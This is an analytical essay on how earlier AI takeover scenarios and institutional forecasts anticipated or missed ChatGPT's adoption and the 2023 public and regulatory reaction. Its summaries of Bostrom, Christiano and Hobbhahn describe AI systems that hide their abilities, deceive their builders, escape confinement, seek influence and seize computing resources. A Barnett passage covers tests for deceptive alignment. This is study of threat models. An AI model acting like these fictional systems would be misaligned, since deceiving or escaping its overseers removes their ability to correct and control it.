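# How earlier AI scenarios foresaw, or missed, the ChatGPT shock and the public reaction

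## What happened after ChatGPT was released

ChatGPT is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary written language. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022, and about two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. During 2023 artificial intelligence (AI) became a leading subject for the press, investors and governments, and researchers, executives and politicians argued in public over how dangerous it might become. Philosophers, forecasters, government bodies and consultancies had already been describing possible futures with AI for years in books, blog posts and official reports. Some of those descriptions include something like the events of 2023, but many do not. Identifying which ones do requires an account of the events and a consistent way to compare each text with them.

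### The product

ChatGPT added a chat window to an existing language model. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Developers train one in two stages, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. They first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, but the resulting model has few direct uses. They then train it to respond well to requests.

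ChatGPT was built on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, months before the launch. OpenAI's launch post (2022) describes how the company turned that model into a chatbot. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They also ranked several candidate answers to the same message. OpenAI trained a separate "reward model" on these rankings and used it to adjust the chatbot over several rounds. OpenAI had already used the same method, apart from how it collected the data, for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions.

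OpenAI announced ChatGPT modestly, offering it free during a "research preview", asking users to report bad answers, and running a feedback contest with a prize of up to $500 in credits. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, was too wordy, sometimes failed to answer a question until it was slightly reworded, and sometimes went along with harmful requests.

Much of ChatGPT's ability was already on sale before its release. OpenAI had let programmers build on GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, since 2020, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* treated ChatGPT as an "early demo" alongside another new GPT-3.5 model, davinci-003. Rival companies had chatbots too, but according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had decided against releasing Sparrow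 on safety grounds, and Google was rolling out LaMDA only in a test environment. ChatGPT's release on 30 November changed who had access, because anybody with a web browser and an email address could now talk to such a system for free, without reading any instructions. An author could therefore have correctly predicted how good language models would be by 2022 without foreseeing what happened when ChatGPT was released.

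### Counting the users

Chatterji and colleagues report that more than one million people had registered for ChatGPT by 5 December. This count includes people who tried it only once.

The famous estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023 came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that the analysts gave the figure in a client note at the start of February and wrote that they could not recall faster growth in 20 years of following the internet. They had no access to OpenAI's records and relied on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Similarweb put the daily average in January at about 13 million unique visitors, more than double December's.

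Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gave a more exact figure from the same note of 123 million monthly unique visitors, up 116% on the month before. Dividing 123 by 2.16 gives 57 million for December, which matches the December number in *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF. The figures of 57, 100 and 123 million that circulated that winter therefore seem to come from one estimate, with 100 million being the threshold it had crossed. Wodecki describes the 123 million as "active users" in one sentence and "unique visitors" in another, but these are different measures. A visitor count includes people who looked once and left, and it can count someone twice if they visited on both a phone and a laptop.

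Hu compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took about nine months from its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. The TikTok and Instagram figures came from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile apps, so the comparison is between visitors to a website and users of an app. The gap is wide enough that the estimate for ChatGPT could be well off and the claim of a record would still hold. If UBS had overestimated by a factor of two, ChatGPT would still have gained 25 million users a month, compared with TikTok's average of 11 million a month over its nine months.

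OpenAI's own later figures instead count the accounts active in a given week. Chatterji and colleagues count distinct login credentials on the consumer plans, excluding business and educational accounts. They note that the result somewhat exceeds the number of people, since one person may hold two accounts. From April 2024 people could use ChatGPT without an account, and the study identifies those users by browser cookie, which allows more double counting. A weekly count is still stricter than a monthly one, because someone who uses ChatGPT once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total out of four.

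The numbers for the period after that study come from OpenAI's statements to the press. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the weekly user totals OpenAI has announced since November 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* covers the late summer of 2026, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives the latest figure, from a press briefing on 2 December 2026.

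| Date | Users | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | over 1 million | registered accounts | Chatterji and colleagues |
| December 2022 | 57 million | monthly visitors, UBS estimate | ITIF |
| January 2023 | 100 million or more | monthly visitors, UBS estimate | Hu; Wodecki |
| November 2023 | over 100 million | weekly logged-in accounts | Chatterji and colleagues |
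| November 2024 | almost 350 million | weekly accounts | Chatterji and colleagues |
| July 2025 | over 700 million | weekly accounts | Chatterji and colleagues |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | weekly users, company statement | IT之家 |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | weekly users, company statement | Free Press Journal |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | weekly users, company statement | Mediasat |

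The table gives ChatGPT the same number of users in January and November 2023, but one figure is monthly and the other weekly, so the two rows don't show that growth stopped. The same confusion was possible in 2026, when OpenAI announced a billion monthly users in June and a billion weekly users in August. Between the two announcements, BNN Bloomberg published *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), whose headline doesn't specify a period. The announced figures are also approximate. IT之家 reports 300 million users for December 2024, while the study by OpenAI staff gives almost 350 million a few days earlier.

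Nobody outside OpenAI can audit its weekly user counts, but surveys provide a partial check. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, about 35% of registered voters in the United States said they had used ChatGPT in the past week. Survey answers can be biased, but a share that large suggests that OpenAI's figure is not badly inflated.

ChatGPT's users were ordinary people using it for everyday tasks, though this was less true at first. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggest a gender had masculine names, according to Chatterji and colleagues, but by June 2025 that share was 48%. The first cohort's use also fell somewhat during 2023 before it recovered. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical advice, looking things up and help with writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming made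 up only 4.2% of messages.

### What followed in 2023

Money moved early. In January 2023 Microsoft announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The worries that Hu mentioned at the start of February were about cheating in schools and universities and about misinformation. The events that people now associate with the year came after that:

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, dated its open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
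- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate and asked for regulation.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- 30 October: President Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.
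- 1–2 November: the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI risk.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A scenario is a written account of one possible future as a sequence of events, usually without probabilities. A probability forecast is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a given date. People often call both predictions, but they fail in different ways.

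Suppose that in November 2022 one forecaster gave a 10% chance, and another a 60% chance, that some chatbot would have 100 million monthly users by the end of January. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If it happened, the 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since unlikely things do happen, but a long run of scores can be used to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The event also needs a precise definition. It happened if "users" means monthly visitors, according to the UBS estimate, but very probably did not if it means weekly logged-in accounts, since OpenAI passed 100 million of those only around November 2023.

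A scenario has no number to grade, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Its author may well have known this and written it anyway, to make a mechanism vivid or to see where their assumptions led. Grading whole scenarios as true or false would fail nearly all of them, including the useful ones. It is fairer to grade only the parts that bear on the question.

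### The four measures and the marks

Four parts bear on the ChatGPT shock.

- Mass use: ordinary people using an AI product in very large numbers. A future in which companies adopt AI for their own operations is at best half of this.
- Attention: media coverage, investment excitement and everyday talk about AI.
- Risk concern: the share of the public that worries about harm from AI, up to and including human extinction. The pause letter and the extinction statement are evidence about researchers and executives. Only polls can measure the public.
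- Official response: laws, orders, hearings and summits that attention or concern prompted. The prompting matters. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the existence of that law is no response to ChatGPT, although legislators reworked its rules for general-purpose models in 2023.

On each measure, a text scores 0 if it is wrong or doesn't address the matter, 1 if it is partly right, and 2 if it is right. A text is partly right if, for example, it predicts the correct event but on a far smaller scale or at a quite different date. The 0 score is the crudest because it covers both an author who wrote that the public would pay no attention and an author who never mentioned the public. A scenario's silence is weak evidence of what its author expected, so it helps to know whether a text scored 0 for a wrong prediction or for silence.

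Only texts published before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are scored, and if an author later revised a text, only the earlier version counts. Later writers knew about the launch, and within weeks they also knew that ChatGPT had attracted many users. Essays from 2023 onwards can help explain why earlier authors were wrong, but they are not scored.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) shows why the four marks have to stay separate. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote, in a post that The Decoder reproduced, that science fiction had been right about talking to computers in plain language, and *Her* supports him. In the film, a lonely man in Los Angeles buys a talking operating system and falls in love with it. Passers-by murmur to theirs, and his friend Amy grows close to another. The one he loves turns out to be talking with thousands of other people at once. Yet nobody in the film calls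 for a pause, no legislature holds a hearing, and the sharpest objection comes from the man's estranged wife, who thinks he is hiding from real people.

Jonze's film doesn't count as a scenario because only written accounts do, but it is easy to score. It gets 2 for mass use, 1 for attention, since people talk about the systems without much excitement in the press or the markets, and 0 for both risk concern and official response, for a total of 3 out of 8. A story in which frightened governments rush to sign treaties over a machine that hardly anyone has used and that gets only some press coverage would also score 3, even though it would be wrong about nearly everything Jonze got right.

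## The case that AI takeover stories assumed an inattentive public

Jonze left fear and politics out of *Her*, which is less strange in a love story than in a story written as a warning. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that many accounts of AI destroying or overpowering humanity make the same omission. In these accounts, society fails to see the danger until it is too late, or sees it and does very little. Barnett called this premise "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and thought the events of 2023 had shown it to be false.

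### Barnett's argument

Barnett was writing for effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors had funded much of the research on AI risk. He published on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit and two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In the stories he had in mind, governments put no substantial safety rules on AI, and humanity survives only if a few researchers pull off a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that permanently changes the situation.

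Barnett conceded that most authors leave the premise implicit, and he quoted only two. One was the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose story *The next decades might be wild* (2022) has AI disasters in the 2030s that drop out of the news within days. The other was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Barnett also quoted a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers building a world-changing AI in a basement, and thought the premise was clearest in stories like that one, where AI goes from hidden and powerless to dominant very quickly.

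He contrasted this with the executive order, the Bletchley summit, the Senate hearing and the talk of legislation around it, the pause letter, the extinction statement, and the heavy press coverage of language models. He was impressed that governments were already acting while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. If society reacts this strongly now, it should react more strongly to systems that do real damage.

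The list covers official response and attention but doesn't measure ordinary people's concern about AI risk, so the "popular, growing fears" that Barnett expected to drive later rules are part of his forecast.

Barnett also argued from the timing that language models, not a special push from effective altruists, had prompted these events. The cause matters for the forecast because a response to a campaign could end when the campaign does, while a response to new products should recur with each stronger product. Ulrik Horn disagreed in a reply under Barnett's essay. He pointed to a ranking of AI think tanks that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above the much older Chatham House, and suggested that politicians were moving because of such groups' earlier work. Horn admitted that he had not looked closely at how the ranking worked. Still, the pause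 letter and the extinction statement both came from non-profits that campaign on these risks. The Future of Life Institute had been organising open letters on AI since 2015 without anything like the reaction of 2023, so ChatGPT probably explains the timing and the earlier work explains much of what people said once they had an audience.

Barnett inferred from these events that substantial regulation would come by default. He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, and to tighten them as abilities grew. He argued that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that AI would improve visibly over years, leaving time to study its failures. He also argued that people naturally care about AI not killing everyone.

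Barnett tested the inference on a hard case, whether regulators would require tests for deception. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had told him that he did not expect rules requiring any test "robust to deceptive alignment", in which an AI behaves well under examination while pursuing other goals. Barnett gave a probability of 60–90% that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The methods he imagined included putting a model in a simulated environment, altering its internal numbers until it was "drunk" and then questioning it, and training a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that any would be foolproof.

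He concluded that if rules are coming anyway, effective altruists should worry less about whether they arrive and more about whether they are good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal in the US to break digital locks even when no copyright was infringed, and which by some accounts discouraged research on cryptography.

### Stories in which nobody outside the project knows

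Barnett quoted two authors, which is a small sample for a claim about a whole genre. Adding three other well-known takeover stories, by Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Paul Christiano, gives a better test. The useful questions about each story are who builds the AI, who knows about it, and what everyone else does.

Yudkowsky described his version in June 2011, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. He said that he and like-minded people tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team of programmers, much like the AGI projects of the time, adds some deep insights to the published science. After working in private for a while, the team builds an AI clever enough to rewrite its own program. Each improvement makes the AI better at improving itself, which leads to an "intelligence explosion" within weeks or hours. The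 team knows what is happening, but the public plays no part.

The question he had come to debate partly explains that silence. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the motion was that whoever first reached an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke in favour. The audience split 45 to 40 for him before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson after it, but nobody had asked them whether the public would care. The basement did reflect Yudkowsky's own position, though. The listener who typed up *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* did so because Yudkowsky's remarks, taken together, stated that position well and concisely. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that AI based on deep learning, the method behind modern language models, advanced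 faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, tells a longer version in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the AI deceives even its builders. Researchers create a "seed AI" that improves its own design until it far surpasses them. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and acting docile. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it persuades them to connect it or hacks its way out. When it no longer needs secrecy, it strikes. In Bostrom's illustration, tiny factories all over the globe release nerve gas or insect-sized robots at the same moment. The public first learns of the AI from this attack.

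The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a large technology company whose colleagues regard them as harmless dreamers. The team builds Prometheus, an AI that specialises in designing better AI, and uses it to earn money, first by doing small online jobs and then by making animated films and television series. Shell companies hide where the products come from. Prometheus's inventions set off a technology boom, its news channels win the public's trust, and the Omegas use that trust to shift politics until they control a world government. Throughout the story, ordinary people watch the films, buy the goods and vote, but they never learn that an AI is behind any of it.

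### Stories in which people notice

Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the picture of a single AI that takes its creators by surprise. In his scenario, companies, police forces, governments and armies all adopt machine learning, no single group builds the dangerous system, and the trouble builds up in plain view.

He divides it into two parts. In the first, AI is very good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as profits or reported crime, and much worse at pursuing what those measures stand for. People patch the measures when they stop reflecting what people care about, until the patching becomes too complicated for humans. In the second part, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems behave well as long as that helps them gain influence, until some shock, such as a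 war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a series of failures from which humanity cannot recover.

In both parts of Christiano's scenario, the public notices the problem. In the first, many people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and there may be large populist movements for reform, though Christiano expects them to be badly aimed. Some states "really put on the brakes", and then fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people argue in good faith about whether things are going well, because for a while everyone is getting richer. In the second, most people broadly understand the danger but cannot say how large it is. A serious response may have to wait for a clear warning, which may never come if engineers fix the small failures quickly.

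Christiano had already considered the premise that Barnett would later name. In a reply under the post, he listed "people being asleep at the wheel" with war and fast takeoff as things that would make matters worse. He deliberately left them out so that readers who doubted them could not dismiss the basic risk on those grounds. His scenario described people who try to make AI safe and fail.

Hobbhahn's story is the one Barnett used most, and it contains more public reaction than the quotations suggest. Until 2030, people who follow AI adopt it, but there is no "global mass adoption". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that by the end of the decade personal assistants will be as normal as Google was in 2022. Legislators rarely discuss the long-term risk of AI escaping human control because their constituents "don't care" and have more pressing complaints about AI. AI safety does enter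 public debate, but it becomes part of the culture war. The left wants it to be about inequality and ethnicity, the right wants it to be about cybersecurity and the freedom of companies, and every sensible bill gets unrelated additions.

The disasters come in the 2030s. Somebody uses a stolen drug-design model to make a pathogen and releases it at Dubai airport, killing about 1,000 people. No major law follows, and the world forgets within a week. An AI personal assistant tries to found a cult that will break into its data centre and free it. A medical AI takes over a computing cluster, and its operators have to destroy the building to stop it. Countless smaller oddities go unexplained, and news of them is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill". Barnett quoted this passage, and it supports his argument.

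He did not quote what Hobbhahn wrote about the same decade a few paragraphs earlier. In that passage, the public demands AI regulation as strongly as it demanded bank regulation after the 2008 crash. But regulators are close to the companies and fear losing tax revenue, so governments pass some laws that achieve "basically nothing" beyond better poll ratings. In Hobbhahn's scenario, people forget each incident but care about AI in general.

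Hobbhahn published the story on 15 December 2022, fifteen days after ChatGPT's release, when more than a million people had already registered. He knew about the launch, since he told a reader the next day that students could hand all their homework to ChatGPT and get top marks. He had drafted at least part of the story earlier, because a note in it says he wrote the passage on cryptocurrency before the FTX exchange collapsed in November. He published his forecast of no mass adoption before 2030 about seven weeks before UBS put ChatGPT's monthly audience above 100 million. In April 2023 he added a note that his dates were too late and that many events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030. In a later review he again named the dates as his main error and did not mention the public.

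### Schubert's objection

The philosopher Stefan Schubert objected to the oil-spill comparison soon after Hobbhahn published it, in a comment that Barnett quotes with approval. Schubert accepted that oil spills upset people, but argued that people understand what causes them and do not expect many more to follow. The harm in Hobbhahn's story would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year, so people would take one incident as a sign of worse to come and react far more strongly.

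Schubert (2016) had made the general point years earlier in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, writing that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they can see it. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the millennium computer bug. He thought this happens partly because people confuse warnings with predictions. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" can be true as a warning and still be a poor prediction, since somebody usually does act. He presented the bias as one consideration among several and allowed that forecasters sometimes err the other way.

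The events of 2023 support Schubert's view that these stories underestimated how strongly the public would react. Governments held hearings and a summit even though no AI had killed a thousand people at an airport or elsewhere. These events are weaker evidence against Hobbhahn's particular scene, which he sets in the 2030s after years of strange incidents. Schubert expected alarm partly because AI was new, and by then it would no longer be. His other reason, that the systems keep getting stronger, would still apply. A single year of strong reaction to a new product cannot show whether people will get used to AI incidents faster than the incidents get worse.

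### Does a story about secrecy predict apathy?

Defenders of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tegmark have a good reply to Barnett. In these writers' stories, nobody outside reacts because nobody outside can see the AI. This follows from secret development and a fast takeoff, and it would hold even if voters were worried and regulators diligent. It is therefore a mistake to read the stories as predicting public apathy.

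Simple arithmetic separates the two claims. Let *s* be the probability that AI becomes dangerous in secret, and *a* the probability that society does little even when it can watch. The probability of no serious response is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*. A hypothetical writer who puts *s* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.2 gets 0.92, even though he thinks people who could see the danger would probably act. If events persuade him to lower *s* to 0.3, the result falls to 0.44, though his opinion of the public hasn't changed.

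Barnett accepts the conditional. He wrote that in the basement scenario it "makes sense" that society would not rush to regulate, since AI would remain the business of academics and hobbyists. But he objects that the scenario, as Yudkowsky literally described it, had become very unlikely. So the dispute is mostly about *s*. ChatGPT showed that a leading laboratory had strong reasons to put its systems in front of as many people as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the basement scenario. But OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months before the public saw it, and DeepMind had not released its own chatbot at all. A takeoff lasting hours or weeks could easily happen during delays like these. One reader of Hanson's account of the debate had already dropped the basement and the single brilliant insight from the scenario but kept the secrecy, citing the US National Security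 Agency as proof that a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay there.

The reply works better for some of the three authors than for others, and best for Bostrom. *Superintelligence* treats the speed of takeoff as an open question. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was improbable, but he expected one to bring grassroots campaigns and attempts at treaties. He also expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. Elsewhere in the book he imagines a driverless truck ploughing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing on civilians. These accidents lead to public debate and some calls for regulation, but the alarm fades as smarter systems cause fewer accidents. Tegmark's book ends with an account of how he and others founded the Future of Life Institute to get people talking about AI risk, which suggests he thought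 the public could be interested. The reply works least well for Yudkowsky, because he presented secret and sudden development as what to expect.

### The marks

The table shows each story's marks on the four measures, and the last column explains any zeros. Hobbhahn published after the release, so his marks are included only for comparison.

| Story | Mass use | Attention | Risk concern | Official response | Total (of 8) | Reason for the zeros |
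|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, basement (2011) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent on the public |
| Bostrom, covert takeover (2014) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent on the public |
| Tegmark, Omega Team (2017) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the Omegas deceive the public |
| Christiano (2019) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | silent on press and markets |
| Hobbhahn (December 2022), not counted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | none |

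Some of these scores are debatable. Tegmark gets a point for mass use because enormous audiences consume what Prometheus makes, though nobody knowingly uses an AI. Christiano gets his for AI that spreads through the whole economy, though mostly in the hands of institutions. His other two points are for vague public unease and for states that try to slow down, and he dates neither. Bostrom's passage about the truck and the drone would earn one point for attention and one for risk concern if it stood alone.

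No author in the table describes a public that sees the whole danger and ignores it, though Hobbhahn's forgotten incidents come closest. Barnett's premise is that society will either not notice or do too little. Doing too little fits all five stories, while not noticing fits only the three that involve secrecy, and happens there because of it. None of the four earlier authors pictured millions of ordinary people talking to an AI and then arguing about it, so Barnett's criticism holds on that point however one interprets the secrecy.

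Replying to Barnett, a commenter with the username JWS argued that well-known quantitative models of AI progress also don't account for an alarmed society slowing development. JWS named Open Philanthropy's "Bio Anchors" report, which estimates when AI could transform the economy based on how much computing power that would take, and thought such models should carry a prominent warning about the omission.

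### From attention to regulation

Barnett's second inference, that a year of attention means substantial regulation will come by default, needs more support than the first. Harrison Durland, in another reply to Barnett, asked for base rates on how often a burst of political talk ends in real action. He feared that governments would delay the rules, water them down or aim them at lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. He still thought that recent weeks should shake anyone who had expected governments to do nothing. Nobody in the discussion produced the case studies he wanted. President Trump revoked the executive order, Barnett's first piece of evidence, less than fifteen months after its signing.

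Other evidence favoured Barnett. Within a week of the essay, a commenter, SammyDMartin, pointed out that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could deceive their human operators. The institute planned this before anyone had demonstrated deceptive alignment in a real system, which is more foresight than Habryka's pessimism would suggest. But government testing falls short of a legal requirement that models pass the tests, and Barnett's forecast concerned the United States.

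Greg Colbourn thought the argument missed the larger question. He found it worrying that a moratorium had not been up for discussion at Bletchley, and wrote that people were accepting risks from AGI at least a thousand times higher than those they accept from nuclear power. Barnett had allowed that the problem might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation but saw no strong evidence for this, while Colbourn saw no strong evidence against it. More public attention would not settle that disagreement, which is about how hard it is to make AI safe.

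The forecast about deception remains open until the end of 2034. If the United States has adopted such rules by then, the low end of Barnett's range will earn a Brier score of 0.16 and the high end 0.01. If it has not, the scores will be 0.36 and 0.81. The result will depend heavily on who judges which requirements are "sensible" and on whether a single state's law counts. Barnett posted a question on Manifold, a prediction-market site, to spell out the conditions.

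## The case that official and business reports looked at firms and missed the consumer

Few people read AI takeover stories before 2022, and a minister or company director who wanted to know what AI would do was more likely to read a report from a consultancy, a university or a government agency. Of six well-known texts published between 2016 and 2021, only one fits well with the common claim that such reports predicted AI would spread quietly through companies, and so missed both the consumer and the public reaction. This section compares where each text predicted ordinary people would encounter AI and how it predicted the public would respond. The other five put AI in people's cars, homes and phones, but were mostly wrong about what kind of product it would be and how fast it would arrive.

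### A model made of companies

An economic simulation by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company, fits this case. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the full account. A summary, *Notes from the AI frontier*, is on McKinsey's website.

The researchers used the company as their unit of analysis. A company "adopts" AI when it invests in any of five technologies, even for a trial: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, advanced machine learning, and software that automates routine office tasks. It "fully absorbs" AI when it uses all five throughout its operations. The researchers used surveys of companies and executives to estimate how quickly firms would move from adoption to full absorption. In their average simulation, adoption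 rises from 33% of companies in 2018 to 70% by 2030, and full absorption rises from 3% to about 35%. These percentages are weighted by economic activity, so large companies count for far more than small ones.

The researchers then estimated how adoption would affect output. Replacing labour with machines would add about 11% to world output by 2030, and new products and services would add about 7%. Smaller gains would bring the gross total to 26%. Severance pay, retraining, new systems and lost spending by the unemployed would subtract about nine points, leaving a net gain of 16% after rounding, or $13 trillion. Most of the gain would come late, because firms pay for the transition before they benefit from it. The researchers warned that some observers might take the small early effects as evidence that AI was overhyped.

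Simulated adoption starts slowly because companies need things such as digital data, skilled staff and managers willing to change how people work before they can use AI. A person with a web browser faces none of these obstacles. Web, mobile and cloud technologies had taken between ten and 25 years to reach an average absorption of 37%, and the researchers expected AI to reach the same level by 2027. The simulated rise in adoption averages about three percentage points a year, while ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly visitors two months after its launch.

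Consumers appear in the model only as buyers of the new products firms make with AI. The researchers said they did not count benefits such as saved time or better health, and they acknowledged in a footnote that they treated individuals mainly as workers and that a fuller account would include "users, citizens, and consumers". Readers interested in AI's effect on output could accept that restriction, but they could easily forget it and take the slow curve as a forecast of how AI would enter people's lives.

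The researchers also wrote that lost jobs and failed businesses could hurt enough people to create "the risk of a societal backlash", which might keep AI from reaching its full potential. Their summary adds that citizens feel an "understandable discomfort" about the threat to their jobs, and that policymakers should show bold leadership to overcome it. But the simulation's itemised costs don't include a backlash, so it has no effect on the $13 trillion figure.

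### A city full of separate machines

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) discusses ordinary people throughout. It comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that plans a report every five years for at least a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel of 17 experts, who described life in a typical North American city in 2030. They covered eight areas, including transport, home robots, health care, education and entertainment.

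The panel expected most people's first experience of AI in physical form to be a self-driving car, and thought this would strongly shape public opinion of AI. Once the hardware was safe, the cars might enter daily life "so suddenly as to surprise the public", which would need time to adjust. The panel foresaw a sudden shock but expected it to come from cars rather than a chatbot. It already had an example of how such a shock could spread, because Tesla had recently sent out a software update that let cars people already owned partly drive themselves. ChatGPT also reached people through machines they already had, and it didn't need vehicle hardware or a safety record.

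The panel also noted that language research was moving towards systems that hold a dialogue instead of reacting to set phrases. It expected that by 2030 people would converse with robots and other entertainment systems, in limited ways at first and then in increasingly human ones, and that these systems would develop traits such as emotion and empathy. Companies were already working on personal companion robots. The panel admitted that people's enthusiasm for AI-driven entertainment had surprised observers, since few had predicted that anyone would spend hours at a time interacting with a display.

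The panel did not picture a single conversational program that hundreds of millions of people would use for everything, probably because of how it understood the technology. The experts found no "general purpose" AI and wrote that each application needed years of research and its own careful construction. On that view, consumers would meet AI as separate products from separate industries, each improving at its own speed. The panel drew this conclusion itself, writing that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". The premise did not hold for large language models, because a developer could train one once and its users could then find the applications for themselves. The education chapter describes software that helps to mark students' essays, whereas in early 2023 people worried about software that wrote them.

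In its policy section, the panel wrote that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data can occasionally lead to "novel, game-changing applications". That fairly describes the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, but the panel offered the point as a qualification and built none of its eight areas around it.

The report's predictions about the public were better. It said pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation was "probably inevitable". It predicted that as people came to rely on AI systems for critical tasks, the systems' mistakes would cause a backlash among users. It also predicted that accidents involving self-driving cars would attract more attention than those involving human drivers, even if they were rarer. It noted that losing a job matters more to people than gains spread thinly across an economy. It warned that a society that met AI mainly with fear and suspicion would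 make missteps that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, which would hinder work on safety.

The experts thought most of this fear would be misplaced. They found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and doubted that a race of superhuman robots was possible. Barbara Grosz, the Harvard computer scientist who led the committee overseeing AI100, told Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* that she hoped openness would "avert unjustified fear and suspicion". Here the experts were reassuring an alarmed public, but in 2023 the pause letter and the extinction statement, both warnings about AI, came largely from people who worked on it.

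A second panel, under Michael Littman of Brown University, published AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) fourteen months before ChatGPT's release. It concluded that AI had made "a major leap from the lab to people's lives". Brown University (2021) announced the report with examples ranging from help with choosing a film to help with medical diagnoses. The panel had seen AI reach a mass public, but mostly, as in these two examples, as part of other services, where people can benefit from it without knowing it is there.

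The AI100 panel had also noticed that the public mood was changing. Littman told a student newspaper that public conversation had moved from excitement towards concern about whether people were using AI fairly and ethically, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). Another panel member, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, said the main lesson was the "mixed reception" that AI was having in society. Brown University listed the dangers as discrimination by algorithms and the deliberate use of AI to deceive. Deception, in the form of misinformation, was also among the first worries about ChatGPT.

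### Intelligence analysts, a futurist and ten short stories

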